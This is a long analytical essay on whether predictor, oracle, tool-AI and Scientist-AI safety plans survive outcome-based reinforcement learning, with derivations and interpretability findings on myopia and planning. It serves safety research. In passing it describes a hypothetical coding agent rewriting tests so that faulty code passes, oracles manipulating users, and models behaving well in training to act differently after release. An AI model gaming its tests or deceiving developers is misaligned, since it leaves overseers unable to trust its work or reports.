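# The non-agency premises behind predictor and tool AI safety plans, and what outcome-based reinforcement learning does to each

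## The safety plans, the five premises and the two kinds of training

In AI safety, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring something about. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous are about agents. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, holds more resources and keeps others from interfering, so a capable agent could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile aim. Several researchers have responded by proposing versions of the same idea, a very capable system that is not an agent. It would predict, answer questions or set out options, and people would take the actions.

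Whether that works depends on what "not an agent" means, and the phrase covers at least five separate claims. Some are about how developers train the system, and others are about what it can access or how large its tasks are. Most of the plans either predate large language models or date from when those models were trained mainly to predict text. Developers have since added a stage of training that rewards a model for results, which affects some of the five claims much more than others.

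### The plans

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of existing text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model it produces, before any further training, is a base model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest treating a base model as a predictor of the world as seen through a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. A prompt then works as a condition on what the camera has seen. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, and the model has to produce what that researcher writes a year later, it must somehow predict what happened during the year. Hubinger and colleagues think the most promising approach is to ask for predictions of people doing difficult work in a world without AIs, and they hope to get human-level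 and slightly superhuman work this way. The predictor also has to be myopic, meaning that it picks each output as the best prediction available and never picks an early output to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer in order to predict better, except, as they note, when it is predicting an agent that would.

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), had already described base models in a way that a plan like this could build on. It compares a base model to the laws of physics, and the characters in the model's text to things that move according to those laws. The laws govern a person with a plan and a falling rock in the same way. Given a story about a smuggler who has to get radioactive material across several borders, the model works out bribes and visas, and it would write the smuggler's opponent just as readily. On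 this view, the planning belongs to the character, who disappears when the scene changes. janus also denies that a base model is an oracle or a tool. The model continues text realistically, so it writes something false where people would.

An oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine oracles as a way of living with a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed, and find that even such a narrow system is hard to control. Gwern Branwen lists some of the difficulties in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. For instance, an oracle's answers might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or it might simplify the world so that questions about the world become easier to answer. These worries only make sense if the oracle may have a goal, such as being right as often as possible, and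 the classic oracle plan is to confine a system that might well try to escape.

Tool AI was partly a reaction to that picture. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research group that worked on making AI agents "Friendly", and offered Google Maps as a better model. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, and the user takes it or asks for another. Karnofsky's Objection 2 describes an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both use the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, and a person decides what to do and does it.

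Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the group under criticism, had argued earlier that a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because finding a good answer among all possible answers is already a hard search. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software searches all the time without turning into an agent. They disagree about whether a very powerful search for answers can remain only that, or whether whatever makes it powerful also gives it aims outside the question. That disagreement is unresolved, and much of the current debate about reasoning models continues it.

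Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources and delivers a result. Together, the services could do nearly anything, including develop new services, without needing a single long-lived agent at the centre.

Scientist AI is the most recent of the plans. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains observations and estimates how probable statements are, for use by scientists and as a check on other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a separate agentic program proposes to deploy a software patch and the predictor would forecast what follows. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which requires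 a training process that gives a prediction no credit for the effects it has once someone uses it. Their guarantees cover the predictor, which they say somebody could still build into an agent.

### The five premises

Taken together, these plans draw on five premises:

1. *Per-token myopia*: training optimizes the model only for the next token.
2. *The imitation ceiling*: a model that learns by imitating people cannot become much more able than the people it imitates.
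3. *No action channel*: the system's output has no route by which it changes the world, whether a tool call or a person who follows its advice.
4. *Bounded tasks and resources*: every task ends, and the system has only limited time, computing power and data for it.
5. *No goal over world states*: nothing in training gave the system a disposition to choose outputs because they bring about a particular condition of the world.

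No plan needs all five.

| Plan | Per-token myopia | Imitation ceiling | No action channel | Bounded tasks and resources | No goal over world states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned predictor | yes | partly | no | no | yes |
| Oracle | no | no | yes | partly | no |
| Tool AI | no | no | yes | partly | yes |
| AI services | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| Scientist AI | partly | no | partly | no | yes |

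Some of these entries are judgement calls. The conditioned predictor gets a "no" under action channels because its safety depends on what it predicts. The predicted writings of a malign AI are dangerous even when a person only reads them. Tool AI gets a "partly" for bounded resources because Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed and recommends collecting more where that would help, but has little or no power to collect it. Scientist AI gets a "partly" for myopia because Bengio and colleagues want training that is blind to consequences, which is related to looking only at the next token but is a different condition.

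The imitation column is nearly empty, although people often treat the imitation ceiling as a reason for calm. janus rejects it outright. Bengio and colleagues reject it too, arguing that a system with merely human ways of thinking could still outdo people by running many copies of itself in parallel and passing information between them quickly. Only the conditioned predictor plan draws on it, and only loosely. That plan keeps the model close to the range of human work by asking it to predict humans, but Hubinger and colleagues want to get somewhat past that range.

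### Three components of agency

Bengio and colleagues, building on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. This division is more useful for analysis than the single term "agent", which these plans often use. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. *Goal-directedness* is its capacity to prefer one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and the ability to reason. They call a system agentic when it has all three. Their central claim is that the dangers of losing control over AI also require all three, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk.

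Three of the premises each limit one component directly: the imitation ceiling limits intelligence, the lack of an action channel limits affordances, and the lack of a goal over world states limits goal-directedness. The premise of bounded tasks and resources affects two components. A cap on computing power or running time restricts what the system can do, while a task that ends after an hour restricts how far ahead the system's goals, if it has any, need to extend. Per-token myopia doesn't correspond to any component, because it describes the training process and not, directly, the finished system. It supports the no-goal premise instead. The argument is that if training never took account of anything past the next token, it could not have taught the model to care about what happens afterwards.

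Agency requires all three components, so a system can fail to be an agent in three very different ways. A superintelligent planner with strong aims but no connection to the outside world, a base model with full internet access, and a robot vacuum cleaner each lack one component. Calling them all non-agents hides what it would take to make each one dangerous. The planner would need only a connection. The base model, as Bengio and colleagues point out, would need a prompt that describes an agent's goals and a program that carries out whatever the model writes next. The vacuum cleaner would need far more intelligence.

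Whoever deploys a model sets most of its affordances and can change them quickly without changing its parameters. Goal-directedness and intelligence come largely from training, so a new kind of training can change them even if users still type a question and get an answer. Bengio and colleagues restrict both affordances and goal-directedness in their design because each comes in degrees and either restriction might be weaker than it looks.

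Their notion of goal-directedness is a little broader than what the fifth premise denies, which is a disposition to steer the world. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They don't count a classifier that learns to match its probabilities to the data, but if its designers weight errors on one class twice as heavily, it has a preference and is goal-directed to that extent. Yet the classifier with weighted errors only favours one label and doesn't seem to be trying to bring about any state of the world, and the chess program's preference concerns only the game. A system could therefore prefer certain answers very strongly without being disposed to steer the world.

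### Pretraining and outcome-based reinforcement learning

Pretraining works on text that people have already written. For a document made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model's loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that it gives to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum small over an enormous collection of documents. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. janus illustrates the procedure with the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields one exercise per step: predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on to the end.

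During pretraining, if the model expects "problem" where the sentence has "question", it is penalized, but its next prediction is still based on the original text. Its guess therefore cannot change what comes later in the document. janus bases the case against hidden goals on this fact. Nobody samples the model's output during pretraining and scores its consequences, so janus sees no reason to expect the model to have preferences about those consequences.

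Reinforcement learning is a different arrangement, in which the system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training searches for the way of acting that collects the most reward. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, as developers apply it to language models, the model writes a whole attempt $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, and the score $R(x,y)$ depends on the result alone. One such attempt, from the prompt to the score, is an episode. In its simplest form the change to the parameters after an episode is

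$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. The sum points in the direction that makes the attempt more probable, and the bracket in front decides how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Every token in a right attempt gets the full 0.75, including the tokens of a blunder that the model corrected three paragraphs later. Practical algorithms add refinements, such as limits on how far a single update can move the model, but this is the core of the method.

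Pretraining and reinforcement learning both push up the log probabilities of a series of tokens, and their formulas contain a sum of the same form. Pretraining uses tokens that people wrote and weights them all equally, whereas reinforcement learning uses tokens that the model wrote and weights each one by how the whole attempt turned out. The weight on a token near the start can therefore depend on something that happened a thousand tokens later.

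Developers use both kinds of training to build a reasoning model. They pretrain a base model, usually train it further on examples of helpful conversation and on people's ratings of its answers, and then run outcome-based reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems with results that a program can check. During this last stage the model learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Pretraining has to come first because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts. Under the second formula, if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the baseline, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the episode. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a geometry problem, but a base model has been trained on a great deal of geometry text and sometimes answers correctly.

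It is less clear how much of the predictor survives this second stage. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning as another way of conditioning a predictor, provided that the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities (a "KL penalty"). This is reasonable because, with the penalty, the best possible result of training is the base model's distribution over attempts, shifted towards the ones that score well. That is roughly the base model's prediction of an attempt, given that the attempt succeeds. But a developer can reduce the penalty or leave it out, and the formula above doesn't include one. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether their framework fitted models trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings.

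### Three example systems

Three imaginary systems are the test cases for all five premises. They start from the same base model and go through outcome-based reinforcement learning, but their developers score them differently.

System A is a maths reasoner without tools. Its prompt is a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. It writes a few thousand tokens of reasoning and ends with a number. A program scores only that number, giving 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. This kind of score, which compares the final text with a fixed key, is a reward on answers. In training, A's text goes only to the scoring program. A gains an action channel only later, when somebody reads its answers and acts on them.

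System B is a forecaster. The developers ask it about events that happened after its information ends, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates in June when B has seen nothing later than May. B reasons in text and then gives a probability $p$. The developers already know the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is $-(p-o)^2$. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores −0.04 if the bank raised rates and −0.64 if it didn't. This too is a reward on answers, but the answer key comes from the historical record. B's forecasts can't influence the events because they are already over. Grading B on live questions, with forecasts that traders could read, would train a different system, because its forecasts could influence the outcomes. Of the three systems, B is closest to what the designers of predictor plans have in mind, but a pure predictor only assigns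 probabilities, while B reasons in text first and learns from the result of the whole attempt.

System C is a coding agent. In each episode it works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds a software project with a fault in it. C can read and edit files and run commands, and it sees the result of each step before it takes the next one. After perhaps a hundred steps it stops, and a program runs the project's tests on the files as C left them. The score is 1 if they pass. This is a reward on states, meaning a score that depends on the condition in which the model's actions left an environment. Only C uses an action channel during training, and it earns reward by changing something other than its own text. The score does not depend on how C made the change. C can repair the fault or rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes them, and both earn the same reward unless the developers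 run a copy of the tests that C cannot access.

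## Per-token myopia

People have used "myopic" in at least three senses, and pretraining makes a model myopic in only one of them. The pretraining loss has one term for each token, and each term depends only on the probability that the model gave to that token, but this doesn't establish that the model considers only the next token. Myopia interested safety researchers because a system that takes no account of the future has no use for a long-term plan, such as behaving well during training so that it can do something else after release.

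A model with *cognitive myopia* computes nothing about the future, so it would pick each word without any internal representation of how the sentence might end. A model with *value myopia* can compute as much about the future as it is able to, but only to improve its next prediction. It never makes a slightly worse prediction now to get better ones later. *Consequence-blindness* is a property of training that gives an output no credit for its effect on what comes later.

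Value myopia and consequence-blindness are easy to confuse because both seem to rule out sacrificing the present for the future, but they differ in what the model would be sacrificing. Suppose a model can do only so much computing at each token, and at an easy word it uses some of that capacity to prepare for a hard word twenty tokens later. Its prediction of the easy word gets a little worse, so it isn't value-myopic. But it still gives its best available estimate for the easy word, and the preparation doesn't change the text it has to predict. The model would be steering if it put too much probability on an unlikely word because the text after that word would be easier to predict. Consequence-blind training can reward preparation, but it gives no credit for steering.

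### Thinking ahead to predict the next word

A cognitively myopic model would predict even the next token poorly. English puts "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "banker", so a model can only guess the article unless it has some idea of which noun will follow. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players likewise requires considering the likely replies. In both cases the model considers what comes later only to predict the present token, so it would still be value-myopic.

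*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested the article case on five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the two smallest always continued with "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Hanna and Ameisen then used auxiliary networks to break the models' internal activity into features, each responding to one recognisable concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made them much better, even the mid-sized models that often failed. The base models did slightly better on this task than the versions with further training, so pretraining alone can produce this kind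 of foresight.

### Preparing for later tokens

Value myopia fails because transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, share information between positions in a text. A transformer processes every position through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention lets the computation at one position use vectors computed at earlier positions. The prediction at position 20 therefore depends on the computation at position 5. Training calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the total loss, and it traces this dependence backwards through attention, so it adjusts the computation at position 5 partly to improve the prediction at position 20.

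Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ train position $i$ to predict its own next token, while the terms with $j>i$ train it to compute information that is useful at position $j$. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 terms with $j=i$ and 499,500 with $j>i$, although many of the latter may be very small.

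These extra terms create an incentive to prepare, but a model might hardly need to, because the features that help most with the present token are perhaps also the most useful to later positions. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes things that are irrelevant to the present token because they will probably be useful later. To separate the two hypotheses, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for $j>i$. In these models later positions can still read the earlier work, but training never adjusts that work to help them. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's.

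They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The model reads a sequence of random numbers, and the right answer at each position is usually the number itself, but with probability $p$ it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. A small transformer can compute that sum much more easily if it has already computed each sine when the number arrived. With $p = 0.01$, each sine has about a 90% chance of never being useful, and the ordinary model computed it anyway. The ordinary model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

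The gap was much smaller with natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design on 4.6 million texts of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the myopic model reached 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33. Context therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 nats of that reduction from breadcrumbs alone. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's prediction of the next one, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the ordinary model's stored work but had only its own next token to predict. It scored 3.26, so the ordinary model's loss was about 0.02 nats higher, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly 2% less probability.

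The gap widened steadily with size in Pythia, a family of open models built for such comparisons, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. Training for the myopic Pythia versions started from finished checkpoints, so they kept whatever mechanisms ordinary pretraining had already built at the outset, and their figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2. The experiments show that the incentive to prepare has a real effect that increases with scale, but all of these models are tiny by present standards, and the results don't indicate how large the effect is in a current model.

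### Plans for a whole line of verse

Later studies have looked for plans inside individual models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed the words in the middle of the line to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers injected a planned word of their choice, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

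*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports the same finding using a different tool. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model's internal activity at the start of the next line already contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" internally, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming". In another test, they told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", with only "edly" left to predict, "orange" was the strongest word in its internal activity. The prompt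 had asked for this, but the test shows that a model can compute something that is of no use for predicting the next token.

Claude models are trained extensively after pretraining, so these results can't show what pretraining does by itself. Smaller open models show less planning. Hanna and Ameisen also asked the Qwen3 models for couplets, and changing the stored rhyme in the larger ones changed the rhyme they produced about 40% of the time. But the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old words had. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break in larger models across three families, but that most of the models don't use it there. Every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion relied throughout on the last word of the first line instead. Only particular models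 plan a whole line, and scale alone doesn't explain which ones do.

Some of this looks like steering, but in pretraining it is still prediction. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit planning as selecting the next token in preparation for a predicted future one. A model that writes "coming" because it expects to write "fight" later fits that description. Poets heading for "fight" write "coming" more often than poets heading for "light", so working out the poet's likely rhyme improves the model's estimate of the next word. The model gets no credit for making "fight" easier to predict by putting "coming" before it, because the poet has already written both words.

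Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this arrangement, called teacher forcing, also explains why plans are so rare in their models. If a model wrongly expects "a" before "accountant" during this training, the mistake increases its loss only on that token. A model continuing from its own text would have to continue from the "a", which would affect what it wrote next. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts to put more pressure on the model to plan.

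### Steering in a corpus of two tokens

A very small example shows why pretraining gives no credit for steering and why reinforcement learning does. Imagine a corpus in which every document has two tokens. The first is $A$ in 60% of documents and $B$ in 40%. (These tokens have nothing to do with Systems A and B.) After $A$ the second token is a coin flip between two possibilities, and after $B$ it is always the same. Documents that start with $B$ are therefore easier to predict. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to $B$ as the first token, and suppose that it has learned the second token perfectly. Its average loss per document is

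$$L(q) = -0.6\ln(1-q) - 0.4\ln q + 0.6\ln 2$$

The last term is the average loss on the second token. A coin flip has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and 60% of documents contain one. At $q=0.4$, the true frequency, the total loss is $0.67 + 0.42 = 1.09$ nats. Predicting $B$ at 90% in an attempt to steer would raise it to $1.42 + 0.42 = 1.84$. The loss on the first token more than doubles, but the loss on the second stays the same. The last term doesn't contain $q$, because the corpus fixes how many documents start with $A$ regardless of what the model predicts.

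In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes the first token itself. The environment then draws the second token by the same rule as before, and the model earns a reward of 1 if it guesses that token correctly and 0 if it doesn't. After $B$ it is always right, and after $A$ it is right half the time, so its average reward is

$$J(q) = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

The network sets $q$ through a raw score for $B$, called a logit, and $q$ rises with that logit at a rate of $q(1-q)$. The gradient of the reward with respect to $B$'s logit is therefore $0.5\,q(1-q)$, which is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ at $q=0.4$. Because the gradient is positive, training makes $B$ more likely, even though the corpus has not changed.

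The update rule for outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the same number. With an average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, an attempt that starts with $B$ gets a weight of 0.3, and one that starts with $A$ gets an average weight of −0.2. An attempt with $B$ changes the logit by 0.6 times its weight, and an attempt with $A$ changes it by −0.4 times its weight. The average change is $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.12$.

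| Probability of $B$ | Pretraining loss | Push on $B$'s logit in pretraining | Average reward | Push on $B$'s logit from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| 0.90 | 1.84 | −0.50 | 0.95 | +0.045 |
| 0.99 | 3.18 | −0.59 | 0.995 | +0.005 |

Pretraining pushes the model back to 0.4 from either side. The reward always pushes it upwards, by smaller and smaller amounts, until it almost never writes $A$.

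The model doesn't need any foresight for this to happen. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove for a simplified model that when the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, the basic reinforcement learning loss is identical to the loss for ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct attempts. In the two-token corpus, 100 attempts at $q=0.4$ would include 40 with $B$, all correct, and 60 with $A$, of which about 30 are correct. Of the 70 correct attempts, 57% start with $B$, so a model that learns to imitate them will write $B$ 57% of the time. Repeating the procedure raises this to 73%, then 84%, then 91%. Every round is next-token prediction on finished text, and the shift toward $B$ comes entirely from discarding the failed attempts.

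For the same reason, consequence-blindness is less secure when the pretraining text came from the model itself. The first token of those documents is $B$ exactly as often as the model predicts. If the model gives $B$ a probability of 90%, then 90% of its training documents start with $B$, so its prediction is correct and training doesn't change it. Its loss on that text would be 0.39 nats, against 1.09 if the probability were 40%. The ordinary update still doesn't push the model towards the easier text, but it no longer pulls it back either, because the text now depends on what the model predicts. Any filter on the text then pushes the model towards the kind of text the filter keeps. A developer who trains each version of a model on the previous version's most successful outputs is running the procedure from the last paragraph, one version at a time. Text from an unrelated model is less of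 a problem, since the new model can't affect it.

### Credit within the transcript

Each token in a reasoning model's chain of thought works like the first token in the two-token corpus. It becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards, and reinforcement learning weights it by how the whole attempt turned out. Training therefore reinforces writing that improves the model's own later inputs, so the model is no longer consequence-blind within the transcript.

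Wang and colleagues show how this affects planning in a simple setting. They treat planning as finding a path between two points in a graph of 100 points, and train a one-layer transformer to write out the path. Supervised training on example paths teaches the model how often each next step followed in the examples, given the current point and the target. It doesn't teach the model to combine parts of different examples into a new route. Under reinforcement learning, the model tries its own paths and gets a reward only at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that the score of any next step from which the model can't reach the target keeps falling, so training lowers the probability of a step because of where it leads. The proof assumes that the model's output depends only on the current point and the target, which held in their experiments but is unrealistic for a model that writes English.

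They also find a cost. When several correct paths exist, the basic algorithm keeps narrowing the range that the model uses, even after it gets every training problem right. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Hubinger and colleagues require, preserves some variety at the expense of accuracy. The penalty's effect on steering is easy to work out in the two-token corpus. If $\beta$ is its strength, the best policy has

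$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.4}{0.6}\,e^{0.5/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the model settles at 52% for $B$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it settles at 99%. A stronger penalty keeps it closer to 40%, but no finite penalty returns it to exactly 40%, so the penalty limits how far the model steers without restoring consequence-blindness.

Training still calculates the gradient token by token, and a reasoning model still only ever produces the next token. But producing one token at a time is how the model writes, and the premise was about what training gives it credit for.

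### The three systems

System A, the maths reasoner, loses consequence-blindness over its own text. Suppose that most written solutions to a type of geometry problem begin by comparing angles, and a minority begin by placing the figure on coordinates. A base model would start its solutions in roughly those proportions. If A gets the right answer more often from coordinates, reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token that commits it to coordinates, even though people use them less often. Phrases such as "let me check that again" also become more likely if checking leads to right answers, even though polished human solutions rarely contain them. A can't change the answer key, so during training it can steer only its own later reasoning and final answer.

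System B, the forecaster, steers its reasoning in the same way. On a set of questions where the event happens 80% of the time, reasoning that ends in a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.16 on average, and reasoning that ends in 0.6 scores −0.20. Training therefore favours the tokens that lead to 0.8. This is harmless in itself, since B is rewarded for steering towards accurate forecasts.

B can't raise its score as the model did with the two-token corpus, by making the thing it has to guess more predictable. The fixed historical record prevents that, but only because of how the developers designed the task. The best possible average score on a coin flip is −0.25, and on a near-certain event it is close to 0. If the developers let B choose which questions to answer, or decide what a vaguely worded question means, it would score higher by drifting towards questions with obvious answers. B would then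 be influencing how difficult its task was, even though the scoring rule was the same and each forecast might still be honest.

System C's case most closely resembles the two-token corpus. C's transcript includes the output of the commands it runs, so its early tokens determine what the computer sends back. Running the tests first may produce an error message that names the faulty line, and deleting a complicated file may make every later step simpler. C gets credit for either action if the tests pass at the end. Unlike A and B, C learns to influence future inputs that come from outside itself. C's score also depends on the files it leaves behind, but whether credit for effects outside the transcript gives a system goals about the world is a separate question, as is whether credit can pass from one episode to another.

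### Whether myopia ever implied safety

The case for caring about consequence-blindness is fairly strong, because resisting shutdown, gathering resources and making self-fulfilling prophecies all work through the effects of a model's outputs. If training never gave credit for such effects, it never directly selected for these behaviours. janus's argument about base models in *Simulators* relies on this, and so does the hope that a predictor won't simplify the world to make prediction easier.

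A consequence-blind predictor can still predict people who aren't consequence-blind. If a prompt tells a story about an executive who is manipulating a board of directors, and the model has to write the executive's next email, a good predictor will write a manipulative email because such a person would send one. Training gave the model no credit for the email's effect on anybody, but that doesn't make the email any less manipulative. In principle, a consequence-blind system could learn to imitate an agent with any aims.

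janus holds that the aims belong only to the character. If so, the problem is different from that of a model with its own aims, and perhaps more manageable, because a prompt can call for a different character. But somebody then has to make sure that the prompt reliably produces the right one, and Hubinger and colleagues spend much of their effort on this difficulty. Consequence-blindness therefore removes one source of dangerous behaviour, but the character's aims can still be another.

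Another objection is that training incentives are not constraints on the finished model. Pretraining never rewards a network for caring about the effects of its words, but it doesn't penalise this either if the network predicts equally well. There is no convincing argument that pretraining favours such a network over a plain predictor, and no proof that it rules one out. Some advocates of myopia hoped to settle this by inspecting the model. Detecting any planning across steps should be easier than measuring how far ahead a plan extends, so a strictly myopic system would be easier to verify than one that is myopic only beyond the end of its task. The rhyme experiments have weakened that hope, since they found planning across steps in models that were only completing a poem.

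The scales also differ, since a plan for the end of a line of verse covers a dozen tokens and a plan to mislead a developer might cover months. A program can remove much of a model's within-sentence myopia without any training, by keeping several candidate continuations and outputting the one with the highest total probability. This seems very unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. Next-token myopia may be the wrong thing to measure, and researchers who hold this view would rather look directly for signs that a model is deceiving its developers.

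Even if myopia never implied much, reinforcement learning changes how a model uses its abilities. The abilities themselves are largely not new, since the model could already represent a likely rhyme or a likely answer before reinforcement learning. The equivalence that Wang and colleagues prove supports this, because each update only teaches the model to repeat its own successes. But after pretraining, a representation of "fight" changes the next word only because poets who are heading for "fight" write differently. After reinforcement learning, a representation of a right answer can change the next word because that word leads to right answers more often, whether or not any person would write it.

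This changes what the output means for the predictor plans. In the two-token corpus, the pretrained model's 40% for $B$ reflects the corpus. After reinforcement learning, the model gives $B$ 99%, which reflects only what earned reward. The plan to condition a base model needs outputs that reflect the corpus, so outcome training on the model's text undermines the plan even if the model never acquires an aim of its own. Scientist AI is less exposed because its training condition concerns only the effects of a prediction once somebody uses it. Credit that stays inside a chain of thought doesn't violate that condition, so a forecaster like System B could still meet it as long as its developers keep grading it on fixed questions about events that are already over.

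## Imitation as a ceiling on capability

The second premise, the imitation ceiling, combines two claims. The *ability ceiling* is that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. The *output ceiling* is the weaker claim that a model will write at a human level when a prompt calls for human text, even if it could do better.

Suppose a model that could beat any living chess player is given the opening moves of a game between two beginners. A good predictor would continue with beginners' moves, because beginners played the rest of the game. The model has passed the ability ceiling, but its output is still at a beginner's level. That limit comes from the prompt, so the same model would write much better moves if given the opening of a game between two strong chess programs.

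### The case for a ceiling

Brandes's *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) makes a moderate version of the argument. It accepts that a language model could in theory pass human level and claims only that text prediction pushes it there weakly. Its main example is chess and Go, where a program that learns to predict human players' moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned to win games through reinforcement learning. Training a model to predict human text doesn't push it to learn a fact that no human has ever known and that has no influence on how people think.

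Twenty months later, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, Brandes argued in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) that reinforcement learning removes this protection, because a model rewarded for solving problems can surpass the people who used to solve them. Brandes still considered pure language models relatively safe, and did not object to training them further for helpfulness as long as this didn't add much capability.

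The conditioned predictor plan relies on human authorship for a different reason. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a strong enough model could do superhuman work, but they worry about whom it would imitate. A good predictor infers who probably wrote a document, and if no human could have written it, the most likely author is an AI, possibly a malign one. Suppose a prompt calls for a correct proof of a famous open problem. The predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that the author is an AI, a 1 in 100 chance that such an AI would get the proof right, and a 1 in a billion chance that a human author would. Given that the proof is correct, an AI is about 1,000 times as likely as a human to have written it.

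Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can safely get at most what some conceivable group of humans could produce. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. A developer could try less and less likely prompts, measure how much the results improve, and stop when they no longer do. Past that point, a more ambitious request only makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. The model doesn't enforce the output ceiling, so the developer has to keep to it when choosing prompts.

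### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the ability ceiling by distinguishing the task of writing a text from the task of predicting it. Someone can write a list of products followed by their prime factors by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model that sees a product and has to predict the primes must factor it. Scientists report the results they observed, but a model predicting their results section has to work out what those results would be. To predict text that contains human mistakes, a model has to know which mistakes people are likely to make, and this doesn't necessarily make it equally prone to them.

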